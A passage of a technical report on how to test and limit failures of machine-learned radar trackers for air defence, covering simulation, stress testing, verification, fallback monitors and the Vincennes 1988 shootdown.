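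The benchmark is a weak test for rare failures. Its 4% limit is 400 times looser than one in 10,000, and 75 runs without a failure are enough to show that a tracker meets it. Repeating the six flights thousands of times with fresh noise does not test the tracker on new manoeuvres. Blair and Watson told participants to design for the general limits on the targets' position and acceleration rather than for the six flights. That rule is harder to enforce when a network can train on the published flights, so a modern version would need flights that the developers have never seen.

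The simulator was also difficult to build. The 1995 round gave no usable numerical comparison because the problem was hard, the program had deficiencies and participants' calculations of radar energy differed. The 1996 version still omits background clutter, reflections from the sea and targets close together.

The simulation simplifies each target to a point whose average echo does not depend on the radar's viewing angle, whereas Blair and Watson note that a real aircraft's echo can change rapidly as it manoeuvres. A hard turn can therefore weaken the echo just when the tracker's prediction is least accurate. Under the typical rule described earlier, three misses in a row delete a track. If the chance of detection fell from 90% to 45%, the chance of three misses in a row would rise from 0.1% to 17%.

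### Flights generated from recorded traffic

Six flights are too few to show how often aircraft perform different manoeuvres. Collision-avoidance researchers instead simulate large numbers of flights using statistical models of recorded traffic. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) stresses that these simulations rely on accurate models of how aircraft move at close range.

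MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *em overview* describes most of these models as Bayesian networks trained on radar and similar data. A Bayesian network is a set of linked probability tables. A simulator might draw an altitude, then a speed from the table for that altitude, then a turn rate from the table for that altitude and speed. It can then draw a new turn rate for each second of flight, using the previous turn rate as a further input. Flights generated this way have roughly the same statistics as the recorded ones.

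The tables are least reliable for manoeuvres that are rarely recorded. Suppose a million recorded seconds at some speed include no turn above 6 g. The raw frequency is zero, so the simulator would never produce such a turn. Engineers often avoid zeros by adding a small artificial count to every entry. Adding 1 gives a probability of about one in a million, and adding 0.1 gives about one in ten million. The simulated frequency of the manoeuvres that matter most then depends on the count an engineer chose rather than on data.

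Data cleaning can remove unusual flying before the model sees it. Barratt, Kochenderfer and Boyd (2018), in *Learning Probabilistic Trajectory Models of Aircraft in Terminal Airspace from Position Data*, reconstructed each flight near New York's JFK airport by minimising

$$\lVert AP-\hat P\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert D_2P\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert D_3P\rVert^2$$

Here P is the reconstructed path, P̂ the measurements, and A the set of moments that have a measurement. The second term penalises acceleration, and the third penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. These penalties remove radar noise, but they can also flatten a sharp turn. Barratt and colleagues reduce that risk by choosing the penalties for each flight that best predict held-back measurements. They also discard flights that look like neither a take-off nor a landing. These choices are sensible for studying an airport,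 and the researchers acknowledge that their model can fit only historical data.

In *Inferring Traffic Models in Terminal Airspace from Flight Tracks and Procedures*, Jung and Kochenderfer (2023) modelled how arriving aircraft deviate from standard routes, so that they could apply the same deviations to a new route. This method relies on a published route, which an aircraft evading a missile does not have.

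They checked their synthetic flights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. This check can confirm that ordinary traffic looks right, but it barely registers rare events. If one in 10,000 real flights contains a hard turn but no simulated flight does, and everything else matches, the divergence is only about 0.00005.

Learned models can predict ordinary flight very well. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti, 2026) fitted a small linear model to each recorded climb or descent and used these models together as the starting range of possibilities for new flights. With radar updates, this method estimated the time to the top of the climb 46% better than the best competing method.

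### What ACAS X achieved with simulation

The most thorough precedent comes from ACAS X, a family of airborne systems that tell pilots how to avoid a collision. It is not a learned tracker. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how engineers first write a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, with up to about 10 million possible states. They assign a large cost to a near collision and small costs to alerts. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes this as a Markov decision process, a standard form for problems in which each action changes the odds of what comes next. A computer then works backwards from the moment of collision, using

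$$J(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J(s')\Big]$$

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, c(s,a) is the immediate cost of advice a, and P is the probability of reaching state s′ next. In the 2012 version, the computation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates where the aircraft are once a second and looks up the best advice in the table.

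Its predecessor, TCAS, uses hand-written rules. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes testing version 7.1 of TCAS in 500,000 simulated encounters with different combinations of equipment and pilot response. One of the scores was the risk ratio, the risk of a near collision with the system divided by the risk without it.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes a far larger comparison, between TCAS 7.1 and ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft. It used close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The encounters came from a traffic model based on more than 12 million hours of European radar data. Some pilots in the recordings had followed TCAS's advice, so the team removed the effect of that advice wherever the recordings included it. Otherwise the model would have included flights that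 TCAS had already made safer.

ACAS Xa's safety benefit was 16 to 24% greater than that of TCAS when pilots followed the advice, and about 47% greater when one of the two pilots ignored it. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer instructions to manoeuvre. But TCAS was more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. That difference was about a tenth of ACAS Xa's overall benefit, and a smaller study might have missed it. Two outside organisations, Egis Avia and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, checked samples of the encounters with their own simulators.

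The study simulated about 2,500 hours for every recorded one. More simulated hours reduce the sampling error, but they cannot add a kind of flying that the recordings lack. By the 3/n rule, a manoeuvre that never occurred in 12 million recorded hours could still happen as often as once in 4 million hours, or 7,500 times in 30 billion hours of real traffic. The model would have had no examples of it to learn from. EUROCONTROL did not model future operations explicitly, and recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service to catch unknown risks.

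Stroeve, a safety researcher at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, also objects that such studies rely heavily on fast simulation of many encounters and have considered sensor errors and differences between pilots only to a limited extent. Sensor errors are a large part of what a tracker has to handle. Air defence also lacks the main advantage of the ACAS X work, which was millions of hours of recordings of the traffic the system would meet.

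### Importance sampling

A simulator can save effort by generating dangerous flights more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. EUROCONTROL did something similar when it simulated only close encounters and skipped the uneventful hours between them. The general method is importance sampling. If f(x) is the probability of flight x in real traffic and g(x) its probability in the test, the estimated loss rate is

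$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{track lost on }x_i]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

The bracket is 1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and the ratio f/g reduces the weight of flights that the test includes too often.

Suppose one real flight in 1,000 contains a hard turn, and the tracker loses 2% of those targets and no others. The true loss rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000 flights. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 flights would most likely contain no loss. If half of the simulated flights contain a hard turn instead, about 100 of those 5,000 end in a loss. Hard turns are then 500 times as common as in real flights, so each loss is given a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/10,000, or 2 in 100,000 again, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million flights to be as precise.

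The accuracy of the estimate depends on f. If hard turns are really ten times as common as the traffic model assumes, the estimate is ten times too low, even though its standard error is still 10%. A developer can avoid this error by reporting the loss rate per hard turn, which is 2% here, and letting the buyer estimate how often hard turns occur. That rate still depends on which hard turns the simulator generates.

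The estimate is less reliable when the tracker fails on flights where failures were not expected. An ordinary flight in this test has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so losing just one target in ordinary flight would add 20 in 100,000 to the estimate and make it 11 times as large. If the test never generates a certain kind of flight, such as a steep dive at the end of a missile's path, the estimate leaves out any losses on it, and nothing in the result shows that they are missing.

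### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures directly. Researchers applied it early on to prototypes of ACAS X, to find likely paths to a near collision. A search program controls everything uncertain in the simulator, which for a tracker means the target's accelerations, the measurement noise and the missed plots. It tries to maximise

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t)+B\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{track lost}]$$

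where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t and B is a large bonus for causing a failure. When a run ends without a failure, the program usually also gets a penalty that shrinks as the run comes closer to one, so it can learn from near misses.

The logarithms steer the program towards more probable failures. Suppose a tracker loses a target in a 9 g turn, which has a probability of one in a million. It also loses a target in a 4 g turn if the radar misses two plots in a row. The 4 g turn has a probability of 1 in 100 and each missed plot 1 in 10, so this second failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000, which makes it 100 times as likely as the first. An engineer could easily overlook it because neither the turn nor the gap is remarkable alone.

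The method does not give a failure rate, and a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, since a better search might have found some. The ranking of failures also depends on the assumed probabilities, which are doubtful in air defence because an opponent who knows that 9 g turns break the track will fly them on purpose. A developer can drop the probabilities and search for any failure within the target's physical limits, but then needs to know those limits.

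### Proving what a small network will do

Formal verification proves that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested. It suits networks built from rectified linear units, which either pass their input on (on) or output zero (off). Once a solver fixes which units are on and which are off, the network is a set of linear equations. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so the solver has to rule out large groups of them at once.

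In 2017 a team at Stanford used a solver called Reluplex to check properties of 45 networks, each with 300 piecewise linear units, that stood in for the large table of ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. Later tools handle larger networks. KalmanNet would be harder to verify than its size suggests, because its gated units use curved functions instead of piecewise linear ones and its memory makes each output depend on many earlier plots.

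Deciding what to prove is harder, because a claim such as "the tracker never loses a turning aircraft" depends on the aircraft and the radar as well as the network. A solver might prove that the gain never falls below 0.3. The lag then never exceeds 60/0.3 = 200 m, provided that each prediction adds no more than 60 m of new error and the plots are free of noise. The 60 m limit is an assumption about how the target flies, and no analysis of the network can confirm it. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software in general, that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

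### Is the simulator right?

All of these methods except live trials need a trustworthy model of the target or the radar. Lambert and colleagues worked out how to check a radar simulator against a single real track, such as one pass of a satellite. They run the simulation N times and note the smallest and largest value of each measure at each moment. They then count how often the real value falls outside that band. If the simulator is right, the real value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of N + 1 values, and two of those places are outside the band. The expected share outside is therefore

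$$p=\frac{2}{N+1}$$

or 18% for 10 runs and 4% for 50. They reject the simulator if the share is too large to be chance.

Errors at neighbouring moments tend to be similar, so Lambert and colleagues estimate the number of independent samples by dividing the track's length by the time over which its errors stay correlated. A 500-second track with errors correlated over 50 seconds has only ten. If the simulator is correct, about 4% of real values should fall outside the band from 50 simulator runs. Three or more of the ten would then fall outside about 0.6% of the time, so three is a reasonable threshold for rejecting the simulator. But if the simulator is wrong and 15% of real values fall outside, the test would reject it only 18% of the time.

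In practice nobody can calculate the risk of accepting a bad simulator because, as Lambert and colleagues explain, it depends on the distribution of the real errors, which is unknown. They also warn that when there are few independent samples, the result can be inconclusive and extra simulation runs do not necessarily help. A hard turn lasts only a few seconds and may supply only two or three independent samples.

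The worked example from Lambert and colleagues also shows why one or two scores are not enough. A conventional Kalman filter tracks a simulated satellite, and a second simulation stands in for the real radar. When the "real" satellite reflected twice as strongly as the simulator assumed, the filter's own error estimates were visibly wrong, but NEES and NIS looked normal. When the "real" radar had a slowly drifting error in one angle, the filter's error estimates looked normal, but the position errors and NEES did not. Lambert's team therefore compares 26 measures, including echo strength, which helps to locate the fault.

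Lambert and colleagues also consider a lazy developer who adds so much noise to the simulator that any real track fits inside the band. They reply that this would make the radar look poor, which a company selling it would want to avoid. That incentive is weaker for a company that only has to show its tracker beating another in the same simulator, since the added noise hurts both. A good simulator must also reproduce the radar's poor performance as well as its good performance. In their experience, developers often forget this, especially when they also make the equipment.

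### Recordings of hard flying

A few real recordings of hard turns could therefore show that a simulator is inaccurate, even if they were far too few to establish a failure rate. Armed forces make such recordings in exercises and on test ranges but publish very little of them, because they reveal what aircraft and radars can do. This prevents outside researchers from checking a developer's results. Blair and Watson complained in 1996 that, without shared problems, many researchers and their solutions were never considered when new systems were developed.

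Public data from flight simulators can partly substitute for recordings of rare manoeuvres. In *Maneuver Identification Challenge*, Samuel, Gadepally and colleagues (2021) released thousands of simulator flights by US Air Force students, instructors and other pilots, with position, velocity and orientation recorded about five times a second. Even for these training sessions, the team removed identifying details and required researchers to sign a data-sharing agreement.

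The dataset contains human attempts at loops, rolls and other aerobatics, which airline traffic lacks, and the true positions are known exactly. But the human labels only show whether a flight is physically plausible, and do not identify the manoeuvre. The team also shifted every flight to a common origin, which erased its real altitude. The dataset has no radar plots, so a researcher has to simulate those too.

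The flying is also gentler than a fighter's. The instructions for a loop specify an entry speed of 118 to 129 m/s and a height of 3,000 feet. A circular loop of that height needs an acceleration of 3 to 4 g at entry, compared with about 9 g for a fighter's hardest turn. The pilots used a desktop simulator, so they didn't feel the acceleration, and none was trying to escape a radar. These flights can therefore expose a faulty tracker, but they provide little evidence of how well a tracker would work in combat.

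### Every retraining is a new tracker

If a developer finds a manoeuvre that makes the tracker fail, adds it to the training data and retrains, the new version may lose targets that the old one followed easily. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Retraining can be riskier than an ordinary repair because it usually changes most of the network's parameters at once.

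ACAS X has the same difficulty in a milder form. Engineers can update the system by loading a new table, without changing any code, which Kochenderfer and colleagues present as an advantage. But the table determines the advice, so each new table has to be tested. EUROCONTROL's study, for example, evaluated a proposed change to ACAS Xa. Simulation makes repeated testing practical because a computer can rerun the same encounters overnight.

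Reusing the same test flights can make a tracker look more reliable than it is. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a tracker, each of which loses one target in 10,000 hard turns on average, and tests them all on the same 10,000 turns. Each version has a 37% chance of a perfect score. If their failures are independent, at least one version will almost certainly score perfectly, and the developer will naturally choose it, although it is no better than the rest. A fair test of the chosen version needs new flights with hard turns, which are scarce. An evaluator can reduce the problem by keeping the test flights secret and limiting how many versions each developer may submit.

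Trackers that retrain themselves in use, such as CASA-KalmanNet, have no final version to test. Their response to a hard turn depends on what they tracked beforehand, so an evaluator would have to test the retraining procedure over many sequences of conditions.

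## Which designs limit the harm a learned tracker can do?

Testing cannot rule out rare failures on unfamiliar manoeuvres, so designers also have to limit the harm a failure can cause. They can restrict what the network decides inside the tracker, or let it handle the whole track and add external checks.

The most cautious design uses learning only to choose the settings of an IMM filter, as in the version that Schlangen and colleagues found most accurate on all three of their targets. The trained part is a short list of transition probabilities and noise levels, which an engineer can read and correct. If training on gentle flights produced process noise of 10 m/s² for a target that can accelerate at 40 m/s², the engineer could raise it to the 37 m/s² or more that Blair recommends. At worst, the result is a badly tuned IMM filter, though this design still handles motion poorly when none of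 the filter's models describes it.

### A network as one model among four

*IMM-based Multiple Object Tracking using a State Prediction Neural Network* (Lim, Paek and Kong, 2026) describes a bolder design, which adds a transformer neural network to the IMM filter's usual motion models of constant velocity, constant acceleration and constant turn. The transformer takes an object's last five radar measurements, including Doppler speed and echo strength, and predicts how far the object will move before the next measurement. The filter, called PR-IMM, weights the four predictions by the probability of each model.

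The test covered cars and pedestrians in RadarScenes, the car radar recordings that Mehrfard and colleagues used to train KalmanNet. The identity score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently each object keeps the same track number.

| Measure | IMM | Network alone | PR-IMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (RMSE) | 2.49 m | 1.27 m | 1.06 m |
| Changes of track number | 695 | 915 | 519 |
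| Identity score | 0.823 | 0.880 | 0.902 |
| Identity score, 10% of plots removed | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.761 |
| Identity score, 20% of plots removed | 0.563 | 0.548 | 0.585 |

The network alone predicted positions about twice as accurately as the IMM filter, but its track numbers changed more often. PR-IMM predicted positions more accurately than either, and its track numbers changed less often. When a fifth of the plots were missing, the network alone scored below the IMM filter, and PR-IMM's lead over the IMM filter fell from 0.079 to 0.022. The physical models were therefore a useful fallback, at least when data were missing.

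The test was easy in other ways. Lim and colleagues used the dataset's labels to group the reflections from each object, so there were no false alarms. The training and test drives came from the same collection, and no test drive was deliberately unfamiliar. The baseline also looks poorly tuned. On objects moving straight, the constant-velocity filter had an error of 4.0 m, against 1.3 m for the constant-acceleration filter, although constant-velocity filters are designed for steady straight motion.

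How much harm the network can do depends on how quickly the filter stops relying on it. PR-IMM updates the probability of model i with

$$\mu_i \propto \Lambda_i^{0.1}\,c_i$$

where Λᵢ is the likelihood of the new plot under that model and cᵢ is the model's probability before the plot. An ordinary IMM filter has an exponent of 1. Suppose the network and one physical model start with equal probabilities, and the plot is 100 times as likely under the physical model. An ordinary filter would cut the network's probability from 50% to 1%. PR-IMM cuts it only to 39%, and would need at least ten such plots in a row to reach 1%. The small exponent stops one noisy plot from upsetting the weights, but a tracker for hard-turning aircraft would probably need a larger one.

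The network also does not estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. Lim and colleagues set the process noise by hand, below the radar's noise, so the filter treats the network's predictions as fairly reliable even when the input is unusual.

### A conventional tracker in reserve

The designs that rely most on the network let it run the track alone until a monitor detects a problem, and a conventional tracker then takes over. Engineers call this arrangement Simplex. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for critical engineering work, traces it to a 2001 article by Lui Sha and lists later uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft. A complex component normally runs the system, and a decision module switches between it and a simpler, verified backup near the limits of safe operation.

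In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, tested the idea on a simulated self-driving car. They made the car's neural network miss a parked obstacle. The car crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer, but never crashed when the safety layer was a conventional laser-scanner detector that could order an emergency stop. However, when the obstacle was in the next lane, the car with the safety layer finished only one run in ten, because the detector stopped it for obstacles that were not in its way. Letting the safety layer use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries raised that to seven in ten.

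Bansal and colleagues also worked out which learned outputs a safety layer may use. An output is acceptable if neither it nor the function that the layer guards influences the other. An output that feeds the guarded function is not acceptable, because one fault could then affect both the function and the safety layer. By this rule, a fallback tracker should not get its plots from a learned detector that also supplies the learned tracker, because if that detector misses a weak echo, neither tracker can follow it.

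The car can stop, an advantage that an air picture lacks. Air traffic controllers can increase the distance between aircraft when tracking is doubtful, but an air defence unit that holds its fire may let a missile through. Bansal and colleagues also assumed that obstacles stand still and that sensors never fail, and neither assumption would hold in air defence.

### Setting the alarm

The fallback helps only if the monitor notices the failure in time. A simple monitor adds up a track's NIS, the squared innovation divided by its stated variance, over the last five plots. For two-dimensional plots, the chance that the sum exceeds an alarm level L is

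$$P=e^{-h}\sum_{i=0}^{4}\frac{h^i}{i!},\qquad h=\frac{L}{2c}$$

where c is the true covariance of the innovations divided by the stated one. With L = 29.6, a sound track (c = 1) raises a false alarm in 0.1% of windows. If the true covariance is four times the stated one, h is 3.7 and the alarm comes in 69% of windows.

A radar that scans every four seconds takes 20 seconds to collect five plots, and an aircraft at 250 m/s flies 5 km in that time. Each track therefore has 180 separate windows an hour. If 200 tracks are all sound and the chance of a false alarm is 0.001 per window, the monitor raises 200 × 180 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour. The table compares other settings for the same 200 tracks.

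| Plots in window | Alarm level | False alarms per hour | Failures caught in one window | Length of window | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 36 | 12% | 4 s | 1 km |
| 5 | 23.2 | 360 | 83% | 20 s | 5 km |
| 5 | 29.6 | 36 | 69% | 20 s | 5 km |
| 5 | 35.6 | 3.6 | 54% | 20 s | 5 km |
| 10 | 43.1 | 36 | 95% | 40 s | 10 km |

A longer window detects more failures at the same false-alarm rate, but it detects them later. Reducing false alarms without changing the window length means missing more failures. A better statistic could improve these figures somewhat, but the trade-off remains at any alarm level.

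The right setting depends on what an alarm does. Thirty-six false alarms an hour do little harm if each only switches one track to an IMM filter that is already running, but much more if each interrupts an operator. In an hour with one real failure, about 36 of 37 alarms would be false even if the monitor caught the failure, which affects how seriously operators take them.

### What the gate hides

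The table assumes that the monitor receives every plot from the target. If it receives only the plots inside the 99% gate described earlier, the sum over five plots for the overconfident tracker (c = 4) exceeds 29.6 about 3% of the time, instead of 69%.

*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that accepted plots need their own reference values. For a sound tracker with two-dimensional plots and a 95% gate, the average NIS is 1.69 instead of 2. If two candidate plots from the same distribution fall in that gate and the tracker takes the nearer, the average drops to 0.91. In the c = 4 example, lowering the alarm level to 24.7 brings the false alarm rate for accepted plots back to 0.1%, but the monitor still detects only about 15% of failures.

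Ignoring this effect can also make a healthy tracker worse. In Or's simulations, one filter adjusted its assumed measurement noise to bring the NIS of accepted plots towards 2. It settled on about 80% of the true variance, which narrowed the gate, and it used 91% of the valid plots, compared with 94% for a filter with the corrected reference value.

A monitor can recover some of the lost information by counting rejected plots. If the radar always detects the target, a sound track has two or more plots outside the gate in about 0.1% of five-scan windows, and the overconfident track has them in about 50%. But if the radar fails to detect the target on one sweep in ten, the monitor must wait for four misses out of five to keep false alarms that rare, and it then catches only about 8% of failures. It is better to give the monitor its own, much wider gate. In the hard turn described earlier, straight-line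 prediction missed by 670 m after four seconds. With a stated error of 150 m, that is an NIS of about 20, enough to trigger even the single-plot alarm in the table. But the wider gate also admits more clutter, which causes more false alarms.

KalmanNet does not output a covariance, so it cannot supply a normalised innovation squared (NIS), but a plain Kalman filter running beside it can. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for a different purpose. A fixed reference filter supplies statistics to a network, which adjusts the main filter's motion model.

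### Detectors for unfamiliar input

A monitor can also be a trained network, like the one in CASA-KalmanNet. Zhang and colleagues trained it to predict a score between 0 and 1 based on KalmanNet's true error. They describe the score as a heuristic, not a strict probability, so an alarm level of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of failure. They also warn that the monitor may detect a slow drift late or miss it if the drift barely changes the innovations within one window.

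Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared several detectors on recorded road traffic. Their data are tracks of vehicles and other road users, not radar plots of aircraft. The detectors watch the errors of a network that predicts where road users will go. The better ones use a running total called CUSUM:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right)$$

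where ε is the latest prediction error, f is its distribution in familiar conditions and g its distribution in unfamiliar ones. Errors typical of familiar conditions push the total back towards zero, and unusual ones add up until the total crosses the alarm level. CUSUM therefore needs no fixed window, and a large failure triggers it sooner than a small one.

Guo and Su scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar case above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing. For one prediction network, a chi-square test, the same type of test as the NIS alarm, scored 0.76. Ordinary CUSUM scored 0.87, and their version, which keeps separate error distributions for easy and difficult traffic, scored 0.93. Separating the distributions could matter for aircraft too, because errors that are normal in a turn would be alarming in level flight.

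When failures are rare, a score of 0.93 can still mean that most alarms are false. Averaged over alarm settings, only about 11% of the best detector's alarms were correct for that network, and about 20% for a second one. The delay was 8.2 steps when the detector was given the distribution of the unfamiliar errors and 12.4 when it was not, which would be 33 and 50 seconds on a radar that updates every four seconds. The false-alarm rate stayed near 0.035. If that is a rate per step, as the paper defines it, 200 tracks on such a radar would produce about 6,300 false alarms an hour. An earlier paper from the same group, *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), reports delays of 3, 5 and 8 samples for three versions of CUSUM, so the choice of error model alone changed the delay almost threefold.

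Unfamiliar radar echoes may be targets. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) trains a network on echoes without targets and treats whatever does not fit as a possible target. A tracker that discarded unfamiliar echoes as unreliable could miss a new type of drone, so it is safer to keep the track and mark it as doubtful.

### Is the fallback any better?

A conventional tracker can fail in the same conditions as the learned one, and in earlier tests switching to one would have helped in some cases and done harm in others. In Schlangen and colleagues' tests, switching from the recurrent network to a plain Kalman filter would have halved the error on a fast boat but increased it by 14% on a hexacopter. In Majewski and colleagues' tests on weaving targets, the learned filter lost accuracy sharply enough to justify an alarm, but switching would still have done harm.

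Bad plots can cause a learned tracker and an IMM filter to fail at the same time if both use the same detector. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* explains that classical detectors lose control of their false-alarm rate when clutter departs from the assumed statistics. If a rough sea causes the detector to produce many false plots, both trackers receive them.

The benefit of a fallback tracker depends on how often it holds the targets that the learned tracker loses. Suppose the learned tracker loses 2% of hard-turning targets, and the monitor catches 69% of those failures in time. If the fallback loses 5% of hard-turning targets and its failures are independent, the combined loss rate falls to 0.7%. If the same turns tend to defeat both trackers, so that the fallback holds only half of the targets the learned tracker loses, the combined rate is 1.3%. A test of the fallback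 has to use recorded or simulated flights on which the learned tracker failed, because a test on ordinary hard turns would not distinguish these two cases.

The fallback must also keep its own track from the start. If it begins from the learned tracker's last estimate, it inherits the error that set off the alarm. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what a developer must show for a Simplex design: that the decision module detects hazards early enough, that the fallback can keep the system safe, and that shared sensors, power supplies, processors or timing do not cause both channels to fail.

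### Tracks that no aircraft could fly

A simpler check rejects any track that implies an impossible speed or acceleration. It needs no training data, and it works whatever the network does. But noise limits how strict it can be. Three successive positions x₁, x₂ and x₃, taken T seconds apart, give an acceleration of

$$a=\frac{x_3-2x_2+x_1}{T^2},\qquad \sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}{T^2}$$

where σ is the error in each position. With errors of 120 m and one plot a second, σₐ is 294 m/s², or 30 g, so even an aircraft in straight flight would often appear to break a 9 g limit. With a four-second scan, σₐ falls to 18 m/s². A limit of 9 g plus three standard deviations is then 143 m/s², which still lets a track jump about 2.3 km sideways between scans. That is enough to jump to another aircraft flying nearby.

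Smoothed tracks allow a tighter limit, but the most dangerous errors can still fall within it. A track that continues straight while the aircraft turns away is one an aircraft could easily fly. Guo and Su's unfamiliar cases, made by altering recorded road paths, also stayed within the limits of vehicle motion, yet the prediction network's average error rose from 7.3 to 9.2 m in one highway test. A limit based on crewed fighters would also reject missiles that turn harder, so a failed check should mark a track as suspect rather than delete it.

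### Agreement between unlike sensors

The last safeguard is to restrict how a track is used, in case it is wrong. An air defence unit could require two different kinds of sensor, such as a radar and an infrared camera, to agree on a target before it uses a track to support an engagement. *GURU* cites the nuclear industry's experience that the main concern is software faults shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. There seems to be no public measurement of how well a two-sensor rule works for learned trackers.

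The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often one cause misleads both. If each sensor supports a false track once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both do so once in a million. If one error in ten has a cause that misleads both, the rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Two radars that use the same trained detector are therefore a weak check on each other, as are two sources that both get their positions from satellite navigation. A camera steered by the radar track is a weaker check than one that searches by itself, because it may find a different aircraft near the expected place and appear to confirm the track.

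The rule also delays or prevents some justified engagements. If each sensor independently holds a real target 90% of the time, both hold it only 81% of the time. Cloud can also block an infrared camera's view for hours. A unit under missile attack might have to relax the rule just when the targets are least familiar to its tracker. Agreement on position also does not confirm identity, because a radar and a camera can both correctly detect an aircraft whose track is mislabelled.

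## What have errors in the air picture caused in combat?

The best-documented accidents involve conventional trackers, fixed rules and human crews, and investigators did not blame a learned tracker for any of them. How errors in these accidents led from the sensors to the firing of a weapon still matters, because a learned tracker would provide tracks to the same kinds of screens, crews and missiles.

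The errors fall into four groups. A tracking error puts an object in the wrong place or loses it. An identification error puts the wrong label on a track that may be accurate. A communication error keeps correct information from someone who needs it. A decision error is a choice to fire, or hold fire, against the information available. Most of the accidents combine several of these errors.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

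On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined a powerful radar with computers that tracked targets and controlled missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), could compare the crew's memories with second-by-second recordings from those computers.

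Aegis tracked the airliner well. It detected the aircraft just after take-off, 47 nautical miles (87 km) away, and recorded a steady climb to 13,500 feet inside a civil air corridor. It also recorded the correct IFF reply throughout, in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use.

The wrong label came from a separate IFF panel. An operator selected the airliner on this panel at takeoff and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The panel accepted replies only from a set distance, which did not move with the aircraft, so it was still picking up replies from near the airport when the airliner was several miles closer to the ship. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, and the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that the panel could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator saw a Mode II code, which only military aircraft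 use. The ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters, so the operator announced a possible F-14. Another crew member then typed "F-14" next to the track on the large screen. Aegis never connected the Mode II code with the airliner.

In the last half minute before the decision to fire, a petty officer also reported that the aircraft was descending, when it was climbing through about 12,000 feet. The large screens could not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a smaller display. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer had mixed up range and altitude, or had called out ranges that others took for altitudes. As the range fell from 15 to 10 nautical miles, the altitude rose from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet, so a call of "twelve, eleven, ten" without units could have meant either.

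In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, blames a reassigned track number. Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, but the computer soon replaced that number with 4131, which the frigate USS Sides had given the airliner. Cox writes that 4474 then went to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When Captain William Rogers of the Vincennes asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet but not the airliner.

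The recordings support part of this. At 06:52 GMT, an operator called up 4474 and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 360 knots, but one crew member later remembered it at 445. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link, but he meant two aircraft sharing the number 4131, not the mistake Cox describes. The timing fits less well, because 4474 had left the system by about 06:53:45, before the reports of a descent reached Rogers. The old number may explain an earlier misreading better than it explains the final reports.

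Sides had the same aircraft on its radar. Its captain, David Carlson, judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because it gave off none of an F-14's radar signals. According to Cox, Carlson assumed that Vincennes, with its better radar, had the better picture, so he did not pass this judgement on. Carlson also thought track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article. On Vincennes, one officer jumped up and said it was a "possible" commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

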